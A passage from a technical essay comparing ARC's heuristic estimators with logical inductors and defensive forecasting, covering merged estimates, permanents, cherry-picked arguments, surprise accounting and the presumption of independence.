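To apply this to heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that runs on whichever expression is drawn from D. They limit its running time because an argument could otherwise make the estimator compute Y. If an estimator merges arguments by regressing Y on the estimates that each argument would give alone, its error is uncorrelated over D with its estimate from any subset of the arguments. This closely resembles error orthogonality, with the average over D in place of the outer estimator. But regression requires the average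 of XᵢXⱼ for every pair of predictors, and these averages can be extremely hard to compute.

### Products of jointly normal variables

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be jointly normal variables, each with mean 0. The problem is to find the average of their product. Christiano and colleagues chose it because it isolates multiplication, the difficult step in estimating the output of an arithmetic circuit.

A theorem that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives the answer in terms of the covariances Σᵢⱼ. One pairs up the variables in every possible way, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the products. For four variables,

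E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

There are three pairings here, but 654,729,075 for twenty variables and about 3 × 10²³ for forty. Computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

A natural estimate adds up only some of the pairings. Adding up even a very large set can take little computation if the set has the right structure. With forty variables, for example, one might allow only pairings that match variables within consecutive groups of four. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of these, but their sum is a product of ten factors, each a sum of three terms.

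For D, Christiano and colleagues draw every covariance independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They make the variances of the Zᵢ large enough for such covariances to be possible, which doesn't affect the answer. Each pairing then contributes a product with mean 0 and variance 1, and the products from different pairings are uncorrelated. So every partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate, and the average product of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

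Suppose two people each add up 100 pairings. To find the right weights for combining their sums by regression, we need to know how many pairings they share. If they share none, regression adds the two sums. If they share all 100, it averages them. If they share 50, it gives each sum a weight of 2/3.

Counting the overlap is #P-hard even when both sets have short descriptions. The proof starts from a formula whose clauses each join three variables or negated variables by "or". For each occurrence of a variable in the formula, it sets aside four of the Zᵢ and uses two of the three ways to pair them, one for "true" and the other for "false". One partial sum contains the pairings that give each variable the same value everywhere it occurs, so it has one pairing for each assignment of truth values. The other contains the pairings that give each clause one of the seven combinations of values that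 make it true, even if a variable has different values in different places. A pairing in both sets corresponds to an assignment that makes every clause true, so the size of the overlap is the number of solutions of the formula.

This result rules out only an efficient way of finding the weights for a linear merge, so another formula might still combine two partial sums accurately. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm produces a merging formula that is quick to compute, 1-accurate and self-accurate. They make a stronger conjecture for heuristic estimators, whose arguments could contain advice about merging. An estimator would apparently need such advice for every pair of arguments, and they don't expect it to merge arguments accurately without that advice.

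### Settling for approximate accuracy

One could instead ask for weights that are nearly right. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator approximately X-accurate if the best correction by a multiple of X is small compared with the estimate.

Drawing random covariances and averaging the products of the two partial sums works poorly, because rare, huge values dominate the average. For example, the square of a product of twenty independent standard normal variables has mean 1, but its variance is 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion. A better method is to draw random pairings from one set and check how many also belong to the other. This estimates the overlap well, and regression with the estimated overlaps gives an approximately accurate merge.

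The method becomes much slower when the predictors are nearly redundant, because the number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the predictors' correlation matrix. For two predictors with a nonnegative correlation r, σ is 1 − r. Compared with uncorrelated predictors, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies 1/σ⁴ by 10,000, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by 100 million. If the two predictors are partial sums that each cover 59,049 pairings and share all but one, the factor is about 10¹⁹.

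If there are just two predictors and they are near-copies, one can be dropped, but among many predictors the redundancy may lie in a combination that is hard to spot. Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would avoid the slowdown, but that the result might no longer be approximately self-accurate. They are unwilling to give up self-accuracy because it excludes estimators that add enormous random noise. Such an estimator would pass the test for X because the definition compares the correction with the size of the estimate, which the noise makes large. They leave open whether an efficient method can have both properties.

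### The permanent of a matrix

In the other case study, which is about estimating the permanent of a square matrix, the regression weights are easy to find, but the resulting estimates can be absurd. To compute a permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. For example, the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant, which differs only in giving some of the products minus signs, is easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1.

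The presumption of independence suggests several estimates of the permanent. The row estimate treats the choice of column in each row as independent of the others. In the example, the rows average 1.5 and 3.5, and there are two ways to choose one entry from each row and column, so the estimate is 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5. Shuffling the entries within each row gives four matrices with permanents 10, 11, 11 and 10, which also average 10.5. The column estimate does the same with columns. The matrix estimate uses the average of all the entries, 2.5.

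| Estimate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Column | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| Matrix | 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Regression merge of row and column | 2/3 × (10.5 + 12) | 15 |
| Multiplicative merge of all three | 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 | 10.08 |
| True permanent | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 10 |

The regression merge is farther from 10 than any of the estimates it could combine, because Christiano and colleagues fit the weights to matrices whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The permanents of such matrices average 0, so a row estimate of 10.5 is evidence that this matrix's permanent is well above 0. A column estimate of 12 is further evidence, much of it separate from the row estimate's, so the regression adds most of one estimate to most of the other.

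With larger matrices, the weights approach 1. For a 10 × 10 matrix in which every entry is 1, the row and column estimates are both exact, but their regression merge is almost twice the true permanent. No other weights do better over the whole distribution, but matrices like this one have practically no influence on the weights, because the chance that all hundred entries are positive is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Weights fitted to matrices with entries close to 1 would each be about 1/2, and the merge for the example would be about 11.25.

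Regression on all three estimates can give negative values for positive matrices. For 3 × 3 matrices, it gives the row and column estimates weights of about 0.87 each and the matrix estimate a weight of about −0.30. A matrix with 9 in one corner and 0 everywhere else has row and column estimates of 0 and a matrix estimate of 6, so the merged estimate is about −1.8. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers leaves the merged estimate negative, although every product in the permanent is then positive.

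Respect for proofs requires some argument that prevents this. An estimator could return a fixed constant for every matrix without negative entries and use a regression formula for the rest. Christiano and colleagues think that suitable constants might make this estimator accurate for all the predictors, but it would ignore all three estimates in exactly the cases where the problem arises. They know of no natural solution.

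The multiplicative merge does much better on the example. It starts from the matrix estimate, 12.5, which does not account for the rule that the chosen entries must come from different rows and different columns. Accounting for the rows multiplies the estimate by 10.5/12.5 = 0.84, and accounting for the columns multiplies it by 12/12.5 = 0.96. Applying both corrections, on the assumption that they are independent, gives 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08. The result cannot be negative if the matrix has no negative entries.

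But this merge is not accurate in the defined sense. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, the permanent averages 0.50 and the multiplicative merge averages 0.41 (counting the merge as 0 for the all-zero matrix, where it is undefined). Replacing the matrix estimate with one that always uses different entries raises the average to 0.47, still too low. With normally distributed entries, the matrix estimate can also be 0 or close to it when the other two are not, and dividing by it then gives a meaningless result.

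### Why ARC rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Exactly accurate merges seem unattainable even for a simple problem like the product of normal variables, and they doubt that any simple algorithm produces approximately accurate merges in general. Accuracy also fits poorly with multiplicative corrections, as in the case of the permanent, because it tests only whether adding something would improve the estimate.

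They consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. Someone who wants the permanent of one particular matrix has no reason to regard it as a draw from a normal distribution, or from any other. Yet merging the same two estimates gives 15 with one distribution and about 11 with another. ARC wants the arguments to determine the estimate, but here much of the estimate depends on a choice that no argument supports. This remains a problem even if, as a Bayesian might reply, everyone needs a prior and D is the estimator's prior over expressions.

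The hardness result is less decisive because it also depends on the distribution. Its proof relies on different pairings being uncorrelated when the covariances are independent and average 0. With another distribution, the regression would need different averages, which might be easier or harder to compute. The computational obstacle is therefore a reason for caution, while the arbitrariness would remain even with unlimited computing power.

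### Averages over days

A logical inductor prices one sentence after another, and nobody has to specify a distribution. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that a fast program can list and that the axioms eventually settle. Let eᵢ be the error on day i, which is the price of φᵢ on that day minus its truth value (1 or 0). Each day also has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices so far. The weights must add up to infinity, so that they never fade out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the weighted average error,

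(w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again as n grows. If it converges, it converges to 0. They call this theorem recurring unbiasedness, and they prove a version for quantities between 0 and 1 as well as for sentences.

The weights correspond to the predictor X, and the sequence of days corresponds to the distribution. If every weight is 1, the theorem is a counterpart of 1-accuracy. If each day's weight is that day's price, and the prices sum to infinity, the theorem is a counterpart of self-accuracy.

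Calibration is another special case. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.80 turn out to be true. For a logical inductor, one can choose weights that are 1 when a sentence's price is very close to 0.80 and fall continuously to 0 on either side. If the frequency of truth among the sentences weighted this way converges, it must be about 80 per cent. Calibration alone is a weak property, because a forecaster can improve a bad record by assigning 0.80 to statements that are certainly true. This is harder to do under general weights, since some choice of weights may pick out just those statements.

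The theorem holds because a trader could exploit any lasting bias. The weighted average moves in ever smaller steps, so it cannot keep crossing 0 without coming close to it. If it stays away from 0, it must eventually stay on one side. The market's prices are then too high or too low on average by at least some fixed amount, and a trader can profit by betting against them in proportion to the weights.

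An average error that keeps returning to 0 can still be far from 0 most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. Someone who cannot compute these digits should price each sentence at about 0.50. But the latest complete cluster always contains at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far. The average price is therefore too low by about 0.40 or more after a true cluster and too high by about 0.40 or more after a false one, although nobody with the same computing power could have chosen better prices.

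The strong form of the theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, guarantees that the average error converges to 0. It applies only if the days with positive weight are widely spaced and a program can determine whether each weighted sentence is true by about the time the next one comes up. In the cluster example, one could give weight to a single sentence, wait long enough to compute its digit of π, and then give weight to a sentence from a much later cluster. The theorem implies that the prices are unbiased on that sparse selection.

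These theorems partly address ARC's objection about arbitrary distributions. A sentence such as "this program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to many lists, including one that varies the input and one that varies the output. Nobody has to decide which list matters, because the guarantee holds for every list that a fast program can produce and for all permitted weights. But like a logical inductor's other guarantees, it does not apply to any single sentence.

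### Forecasts that correct past errors

Online forecasting algorithms achieve accuracy over time much sooner, for a fixed list of predictors. In each round, the forecaster sees information x, announces a probability p, and then learns the outcome y, which is 0 or 1. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, by Juan Carlos Perdomo and Benjamin Recht, describes a general method that works even if an opponent chooses the outcomes after seeing the forecasts.

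Let Φ be a list of predictors, which may depend on x and continuously on p. The forecaster keeps a running total S of (y − p) · Φ over all past rounds, with one entry for each predictor. After the next round, the squared length of S will be

|S|² + 2(y − p)(Φ · S) + (y − p)²|Φ|².

The forecaster chooses p so that the middle term cannot be positive, whatever y turns out to be. If Φ · S is at least 0 when p = 1, then p = 1 works, because y − 1 is never positive. If Φ · S is at most 0 when p = 0, then p = 0 works. Otherwise Φ · S changes sign between them, and a binary search finds a p at which it is 0. The squared length of S therefore grows by at most |Φ|² in each round, and after T rounds the average of (y − p) · Φ has length at most M/√T, where M is the greatest possible length of Φ.

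With the list Φ = (1, p, x), this gives approximate versions of 1-accuracy, self-accuracy and x-accuracy over time. If x lies between −1 and 1, M is at most √3, so after 10,000 rounds none of the three averages exceeds about 0.017.

If the list contains only the constant 1, the method predicts the previous outcome. On the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, … its forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so it is wrong every time while its average signed error shrinks to 0. Adding self-accuracy excludes this behaviour, because the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is 1, which makes the average of (y − p) · p about −1/2.

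Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, show what multiaccuracy and self-accuracy achieve together. (They call the latter self-orthogonality.) Let q be the prediction of any fixed linear combination of the predictors. In every round,

(y − p)² − (y − q)² ≤ 2(y − p)q − 2(y − p)p.

When we sum over all rounds, multiaccuracy makes the first term on the right small, and self-accuracy makes the second small. So the forecaster's average squared error is at most slightly greater than that of the best combination of the predictors, even if we choose the combination afterwards. This is the sequential version of the fact that adding multiples of the predictors to an accurate estimate can't improve it.

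Their algorithm maintains a single learner for a whole class of simple predictors, while the older methods in their experiments maintained 100 and took 20 to 66 times as long per round. It had the lowest squared error on two of four real data sets and came close to the best on the other two. If no combination of the predictors works well, the algorithm's forecasts may be poor too. One can then explain the poor forecasts from its record, because every predictor in the class does little better than chance when each round is weighted by the size of the algorithm's error.

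Full calibration is harder because it requires the errors to average 0 separately for each forecast value, and the corresponding predictors jump between 0 and 1. Noarov and Roth point out that no online forecaster can achieve full calibration as quickly as the two properties they use. Perdomo and Recht replace the jumps with steep slopes, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, and then round the forecasts at random. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends their method from single outcomes to high-dimensional ones.

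### Why the hardness results still stand

These methods may seem to solve ARC's merging problem. Suppose each round has a new set of random covariances, and the predictors are two partial sums over pairings. A defensive forecaster would become accurate for both without counting the pairings they share, because it needs only the values of the partial sums and its running totals.

But the running totals include the true outcomes, so updating them requires computing the average product of the normal variables, which is the #P-hard quantity the estimator was supposed to estimate. The true outcomes supply the information about the overlap that regression would otherwise have to calculate. The bound M/√T also depends on the largest possible value of the predictors, and partial sums over many pairings are occasionally enormous.

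A logical inductor doesn't need to be given the answers, but it doesn't overcome the difficulty any better. It is too slow to count against ARC's conjectures, which concern estimators that run in polynomial time. With enough time, a program could add up all the pairings. The theorems also hold only in the limit, whereas an accurate estimator must have the right average for problems of every size.

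The strong form helps even less with hard problems, because the answers arrive too late. Suppose the problem for day n takes 2ⁿ steps to solve. If day 3 has positive weight, the next weighted day can be day 8, since 2³ = 8, followed by day 256 and then day 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. If the problems stay the same size, the answers arrive in time, but each problem takes only a fixed amount of computing, so the problems no longer get harder.

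One could train a forecaster on problems small enough to solve and hope that its way of merging estimates also works on large ones, but none of these theorems covers that inductive generalization.

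## How estimates change when arguments are added

ARC has no accurate rule for merging arguments, which would determine how far each new argument should move an estimate, but two of its six original conditions restrict the movement. Irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments already supplied. A logical inductor meets neither condition on any given day. Its prices do converge, however, while an estimator that meets both conditions can oscillate forever.

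### Irrelevant, repeated and reordered arguments

The condition on irrelevance is clear in simple cases. For example, a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 should leave the estimate for the same digit of √102 at 4.5. Some failures are also clear, such as when the linear-programming estimator revises its estimates after uninformative inequalities. But nobody has defined "irrelevant" in general, and the obvious definitions don't work.

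If an argument counts as irrelevant whenever it leaves the estimate unchanged, every estimator meets the condition automatically. Probability theory has a better definition, in which a fact is irrelevant to Y if Y has the same average whether or not the fact holds. But this definition can't be applied to theorems, because there are no outcomes in which a theorem is false.

Whether an argument is relevant to an estimate can depend on which other arguments are in the set. A precise condition would have to account for this, so it could not simply call an argument about √101 irrelevant to every expression that does not mention √101. For example, the proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049876 seems, on its own, to have no bearing on the sixth decimal digit of √404, and the estimate for that digit should stay at 4.5. If an argument that √404 = 2√101 is added, the two together place √404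 between 20.099750 and 20.099752. Its sixth decimal digit is then 0 or 1, and the estimate should drop to 0.5.

If two lists contain the same arguments, the estimates must be equal, even if one list repeats an argument or puts them in a different order. Simple ways of merging arguments can break this rule. Suppose one argument taken alone gives an estimate of 10 and another gives 20. An estimator that averages over the list returns 15, but it returns 13.3 if the first argument is repeated. An estimator that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each argument's estimate in turn ends at 12.5 if the 10 comes first, and at 10 if the 20 comes first.

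Any estimator can be made to satisfy the condition by first sorting its arguments alphabetically and deleting duplicates. This achieves little of the condition's purpose, since rewording an argument could change its position in the sorted list and so change the estimate. A reworded argument also formally counts as new, even if it adds nothing to one already in the set, so only the informal condition on irrelevance covers it.

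### Why a good argument can make an estimate worse

One might also want every argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further away. Christiano and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and deliberately left it off their list.

Their example is the sum A + B + C, where each term is 1 or −1 and nobody knows which. The estimate of each term is 0, so the estimate of the sum is 0. Someone then supplies a correct proof that A = 1, and the estimate of the sum rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

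| B | C | True sum | Error before the proof | Error after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof improves the estimate in three of the four cases and lowers the average squared error from 3 to 2. An estimator that cannot distinguish the four cases must return the same number in all of them. That number must lie between −2 and 0 to avoid increasing the error when the sum is −1, and between 0 and 2 to avoid increasing it when the sum is 1. Only 0 satisfies both conditions, so the proof could not change the estimate of the sum. But the estimator must return 1 for A once it has the proof, and linearity then requires it to return 1 for the sum. Monotonic improvement is therefore incompatible with conditions that ARC wants.

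The proof is progress in one sense, because it narrows the possible range of the sum from between −3 and 3 to between −1 and 3, and no later proof can widen that range. But the best guess can still move away from the true value as the range shrinks.

### Cherry-picked arguments

The proof in the example is misleading by bad luck, but someone who chooses the arguments can mislead on purpose, as when selecting high square-root digits raised the estimate of the digits' sum to 109.5. An appendix to the 2022 paper works through a series of increasingly troublesome cases. In all of them, the quantity is built from terms that look unbiased and unrelated, each argument computes one term, and the estimator adds up the computed terms and counts the rest as 0.

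If a sum has 100 terms, of which 55 are 1 and 45 are −1, its value is 10, but someone who presents only the negative terms drives the estimate to −45. The error can be large even when the sum is almost certainly small. If each of 10,000 terms is randomly 0.01 or −0.01, the sum will rarely fall outside the range from −2 to 2, but the positive terms alone add up to about 50. Selective presentation can mislead the estimator in this way until it has seen a large fraction of the terms.

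With some infinite sums it is never safe. Let

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where each f(x) is 1 or −1 and behaves like a fair coin. The squares of the terms add up to about 3.6, so X is almost certainly finite and most likely lies between −4 and 4. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Those among the first million come to roughly 150. If someone then supplies the negative terms among the first million as well, the estimate falls back to within a few tenths of X. It does not stay there, because the positive terms among the next seven million raise it by another 150.

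### Two opposed arguers

A natural remedy is to let someone argue the other side. Suppose Alice wants a high estimate, Bob wants a low one, and they take turns presenting one term at a time. If f(x) is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the terms they present roughly cancel. Christiano and colleagues therefore change the terms so that f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still 0, and X is still almost certainly finite.

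Alice and Bob each present the largest remaining term on their side. About one term in three favours Alice, so her k-th term is near position 3k and raises the estimate by about 2/(3k)^(2/3). Bob's k-th term is near position 1.5k and lowers it by about 1/(1.5k)^(2/3). In round 1000, Alice adds 0.0096 and Bob subtracts 0.0076. Alice's net gain per round shrinks, but so slowly that the estimate grows without bound. It is about 60 after a million rounds and about 600 after a billion. Bob has twice as many terms, but each turn allows only one, so an equal number of turns favours the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces.

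The estimate can grow without limit here because nobody has proved any bounds on X, but proved bounds don't make it settle. Christiano and colleagues return to the fair-coin version and clamp the sum, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1, so that the result provably lies between −1 and 1. Suppose Bob presents enough negative terms to bring the running total to −100, which takes about 150,000 of them. The estimator assigns a very low probability to the remaining terms making up the difference, so its estimate for the clamped sum is close to −1. Alice can then present about 1.2 million positive terms, which bring the total to 100 and the estimate close to 1. There are always enough terms left for another reversal, so the estimate can swing between −1 and 1 forever, whatever the true value is. According to the paper, one can combine this construction with unequal terms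 so that even a turn-by-turn debate oscillates forever.

An estimator that behaves like this may still be linear, respect every proof and ignore the order of its arguments. Its estimate isn't obviously unreasonable either, since −1 is a sensible guess for someone who came across those 150,000 terms by accident, but Bob chose them deliberately. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether the estimator should detect such a selection, or whether it may use the terms as given while a separate measure marks the argument as poor.

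### What cherry-picking puts at risk

These examples matter because ARC wants some estimates to barely change when arguments are added, even arguments chosen to mislead. The goal in the 2022 paper is for a convincing argument, such as the density argument for twin primes, to have a formal version π such that every set of arguments containing π gives nearly the same estimate. How much the estimate may vary depends on the problem. For the chance that SHA-256 can output all zeros, arguments that shift the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but finding one that shifts it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

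Some quantities do allow this. Suppose the terms are f(x)/x² instead, with f(x) equal to 1 or −1. The terms after the first thousand add up to less than 0.001 in absolute value, even if they all have the same sign. An argument that computes the first thousand terms therefore fixes the estimate to within 0.001 of the truth, whatever other arguments are added. Selecting which arguments to include is dangerous only when the absolute values of the terms add up to infinity.

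Christiano and colleagues suspect that the general dividing line is something like this, and that only badly behaved quantities cause trouble. They don't know how to define the line, and they find it disappointing that a proved bound doesn't guarantee that a quantity is on the safe side. They add that if a subtler form of cherry-picking worked against every kind of quantity, ARC's goal would be impossible and the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

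### Charging an argument for what it computes

One proposed remedy is to measure the quality of arguments. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a score in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way. The total surprise of a fact is the surprise of the explanation (how many things in it just happened to work out) plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. The two parts correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of the bound it proves, but both are measured in bits, so one can add them.

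The worked example is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves receive the same bits, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
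| Also, the "not" gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each "and" in one half faces an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip. An "or" gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so noting that the final gate is an "or" takes one bit and saves almost 150. Describing the pattern of "not" gates takes another 15 bits, one for each pair of matching positions, and by itself saves barely more than that. The pattern becomes more useful when seven more bits are used to describe how the "and" and "or" gates match. Together, these observations show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so the final "or" joins a statement with its negation and is always true.

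Cherry-picked arguments score badly. For the hundred terms that add up to 10, a sum of exactly 10 has a probability of about 4.8 per cent with no argument, a surprise of 4.4 bits. Listing only the 45 negative terms adds at least 45 bits. The other 55 terms must then all be positive to give the right sum, which adds another 55 bits. The total is at least 100 bits, the same as for listing every term and far worse than the 4.4 bits for giving no argument.

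But this calculation uses the fact that the sum is 10. ARC mainly wants to explain behaviour that people have already observed, such as a neural network's good performance in training, and the equivalent fact is available in those cases. An estimator asked for an unknown sum has no known value to compare the argument with. The 2024 paper acknowledges that surprise accounting would not stop a cherry-picked argument from fooling an estimator. It would help people search for good arguments to supply, by favouring short ones that explain a quantity over long ones that compute all or part of it.

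The score also doesn't reflect which facts are worth explaining. When a network has memorized something, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. A large network memorizes a great deal, so a search for the lowest total could mostly produce explanations of memorized facts before it reached the behaviour that somebody needed to check.

### Why an inductor's prices settle down

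A logical inductor's prices cannot oscillate forever. If the price of a sentence φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues point out two gaps in this short argument.

The trader's orders must depend continuously on the price. It can't switch abruptly to buying at 0.40, so it starts to buy as the price falls below 0.45 and buys more as the price drops, until it holds one full share at 0.40. Similarly, it starts to sell above 0.55 and has sold everything by 0.60.

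The other gap is that nothing yet limits how much the trader buys. If each dip in the price lasts many days, the trader might buy 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the next and 1000 in the one after. It profits each time the price recovers, but each purchase costs more than all its earlier profits. In worlds where φ is false, its possible losses therefore grow without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. To close the gap, the trader tracks its holdings and keeps them between zero and one share.

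The trader pays at most 0.45 per share and sells for at least 0.55, so it gains at least 10 cents from every full swing of the price. It can never be down by more than 45 cents, even if its current share turns out to be worthless. After a thousand swings it is ahead by about 100 dollars in every world, and its gains grow without limit if the swings never stop. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price must eventually stop crossing between 0.40 and 0.60. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, however close together. A price that never settled would cross some such gap forever, so every price converges.

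For the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, one can calculate a limit on the number of swings. Suppose this trader is number 10 on the algorithm's list. The copy with a budget of one dollar has a weight of 1/2048 in the trading firm. The firm as a whole can gain at most one dollar, and its other traders can lose at most two, so this copy can gain at most 3 × 2048 = 6144 dollars. At 10 cents a swing, the price can swing at most about 61,000 times. A trader further down the list would have a far smaller weight, so the limit would be higher. The price may stay still for any length of time between swings.

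A logical inductor's prices converge for every deductive process, even one designed to mislead. For the clamped sum, such a process could first publish the values of many negative terms, then of many more positive ones, and so on. The estimator's probability that the sum is positive would swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. An inductor's price for the same claim may follow the first swings, but traders who bet on a reversal profit each time, and the price eventually stops responding.

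### What convergence leaves open

The day on which a price settles is unknown, and before then the order of the theorems can matter a great deal. The algorithm uses each day's list of theorems to decide which worlds are still possible, and so how much each trader is still allowed to lose. In the market where one trader values sentences like φ at 0.60 and another values them at 0.20, if the deductive process settles the true sentences of this type first, the second trader uses up its budget and the price moves towards 0.60; if it settles the false ones first, the first trader does and the price moves towards 0.20. Even once two deductive processes have published the same theorems in different orders, the traders' fortunes may differ between them, because each trader's gains depended on the prices at which it traded.

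If the axioms prove or disprove a sentence, its price approaches 1 or 0 regardless of the order in which theorems are added. If the axioms leave the sentence open, the convergence theorem guarantees that its price in each market has a limit, but not that two markets with differently ordered theorems have the same limit.

The logical induction criterion does not limit how much an irrelevant theorem can change a price on any given day. Suppose that on day 1000 the deductive process publishes a result about prime gaps, and that the price of "the millionth digit of π is 7" is 0.10. Raising the price to 0.90 for that day only would still leave the market a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion.

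The criterion does exclude a market that keeps reacting in this way. The price of each sentence converges, so after some day no new theorem, relevant or not, moves it by more than a cent. Similarly, if a tenth of the sentences in a sequence are true, and their truth looks random to every efficient trader, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 0.10, whatever else the deductive process has published by then.

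### Across sets and over time

ARC's conditions relate the estimates an estimator gives for different sets of arguments at a single moment. Given the same arguments, it must return the same estimate, regardless of how those arguments were obtained or what it estimated before. The logical induction criterion applies to a market's prices over time. Two inductors that have received the same theorems by different routes may assign a sentence different probabilities on any particular day, but the probability each assigns must converge over time.

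These demands conflict when someone selects the evidence. The inductor's estimates stop swinging because its traders use a record of what arrived when, including earlier reversals. An estimator that ignores repetition and order has no such record. It could detect that a set of 150,000 terms contains only negative ones, but not that Bob presented them just after Alice had presented the positive ones, or that the same thing had happened ten times before. Someone could add an argument describing that history to the set, but the estimator would then need some way to reason about where arguments come from, which Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition.

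## Presuming independence, and certainty without proof

Before anyone supplies an argument, a heuristic estimator relies only on the presumption of independence, which usually gives a statement about all whole numbers a probability of 0 or 1. A logical inductor's prices cannot converge to either value without a proof or disproof, so the two proposals can disagree permanently on such statements.

### Multiplying infinitely many probabilities

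"Every n has property φ" is an infinite conjunction, φ(1) and φ(2) and so on, so presuming independence means multiplying infinitely many probabilities. If each one is 0.99, the product is about 0.37 after a hundred factors, 0.00004 after a thousand, and 0 in the limit. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that an estimator with no other principle would give almost every universal statement probability 0 and its negation, that some n lacks the property, probability 1. The estimate of 1 for the twin prime conjecture comes from the same kind of calculation.

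The product stays above 0 only if exceptions become unlikely fast enough. If each n from 2 upwards has a 1/n chance of being an exception, the product up to N is 1/N, which shrinks to 0 as N grows. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the product approaches 1/2. In general, if no single exception is certain, the product is positive exactly when the chances of an exception add up to a finite number.

Sometimes the chances of an exception add up to almost nothing. Answering a question from the website Edge, Freeman Dyson suggested that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5, and that this cannot be proved. The digits of large powers of 2 look random, so we can estimate the chance of an exception after checking numbers of up to nine digits directly. There are four ten-digit powers of 2, and two of the nine billion ten-digit numbers are powers of 5, so the chance of a match is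 a little under one in a billion. Longer numbers add very little. Presuming independence therefore makes the statement nearly certain without a proof.

### Fermat's equation

In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues use the theorem to show how the presumption of independence works on a universal statement, and how badly it can fail.

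Fix a, and suppose b is no larger than a. A solution requires a number between aⁿ and 2aⁿ that is both an n-th power and equal to aⁿ + bⁿ for some b. The range contains aⁿ numbers, of which a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ. If k numbers in the range are n-th powers, and we presume the two properties are independent, the expected number with both is a × k/aⁿ.

For n = 4, the first value of a that allows a solution is 6, because 7⁴ = 2401 lies between 6⁴ = 1296 and twice that. The estimate for a = 6 is therefore 6 × 1/1296, or about 0.5 per cent. Combining the estimates for all values of a, again as if they were independent, gives a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution.

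| Exponent | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% |

Further arguments move the estimate for exponent 4 up and down, but not very far.

| Argument | New estimate |
|---|---|
| There is no solution with a = 6, since 2401 − 1296 = 1105 is not a fourth power | 2.3% |
| A solution whose terms share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution | 1.4% |
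| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Most of the remaining probability comes from small values of a, which are easy to check. After a modest number of checks, the estimated probability that no exponent above 3 has a solution reaches 99.99 per cent.

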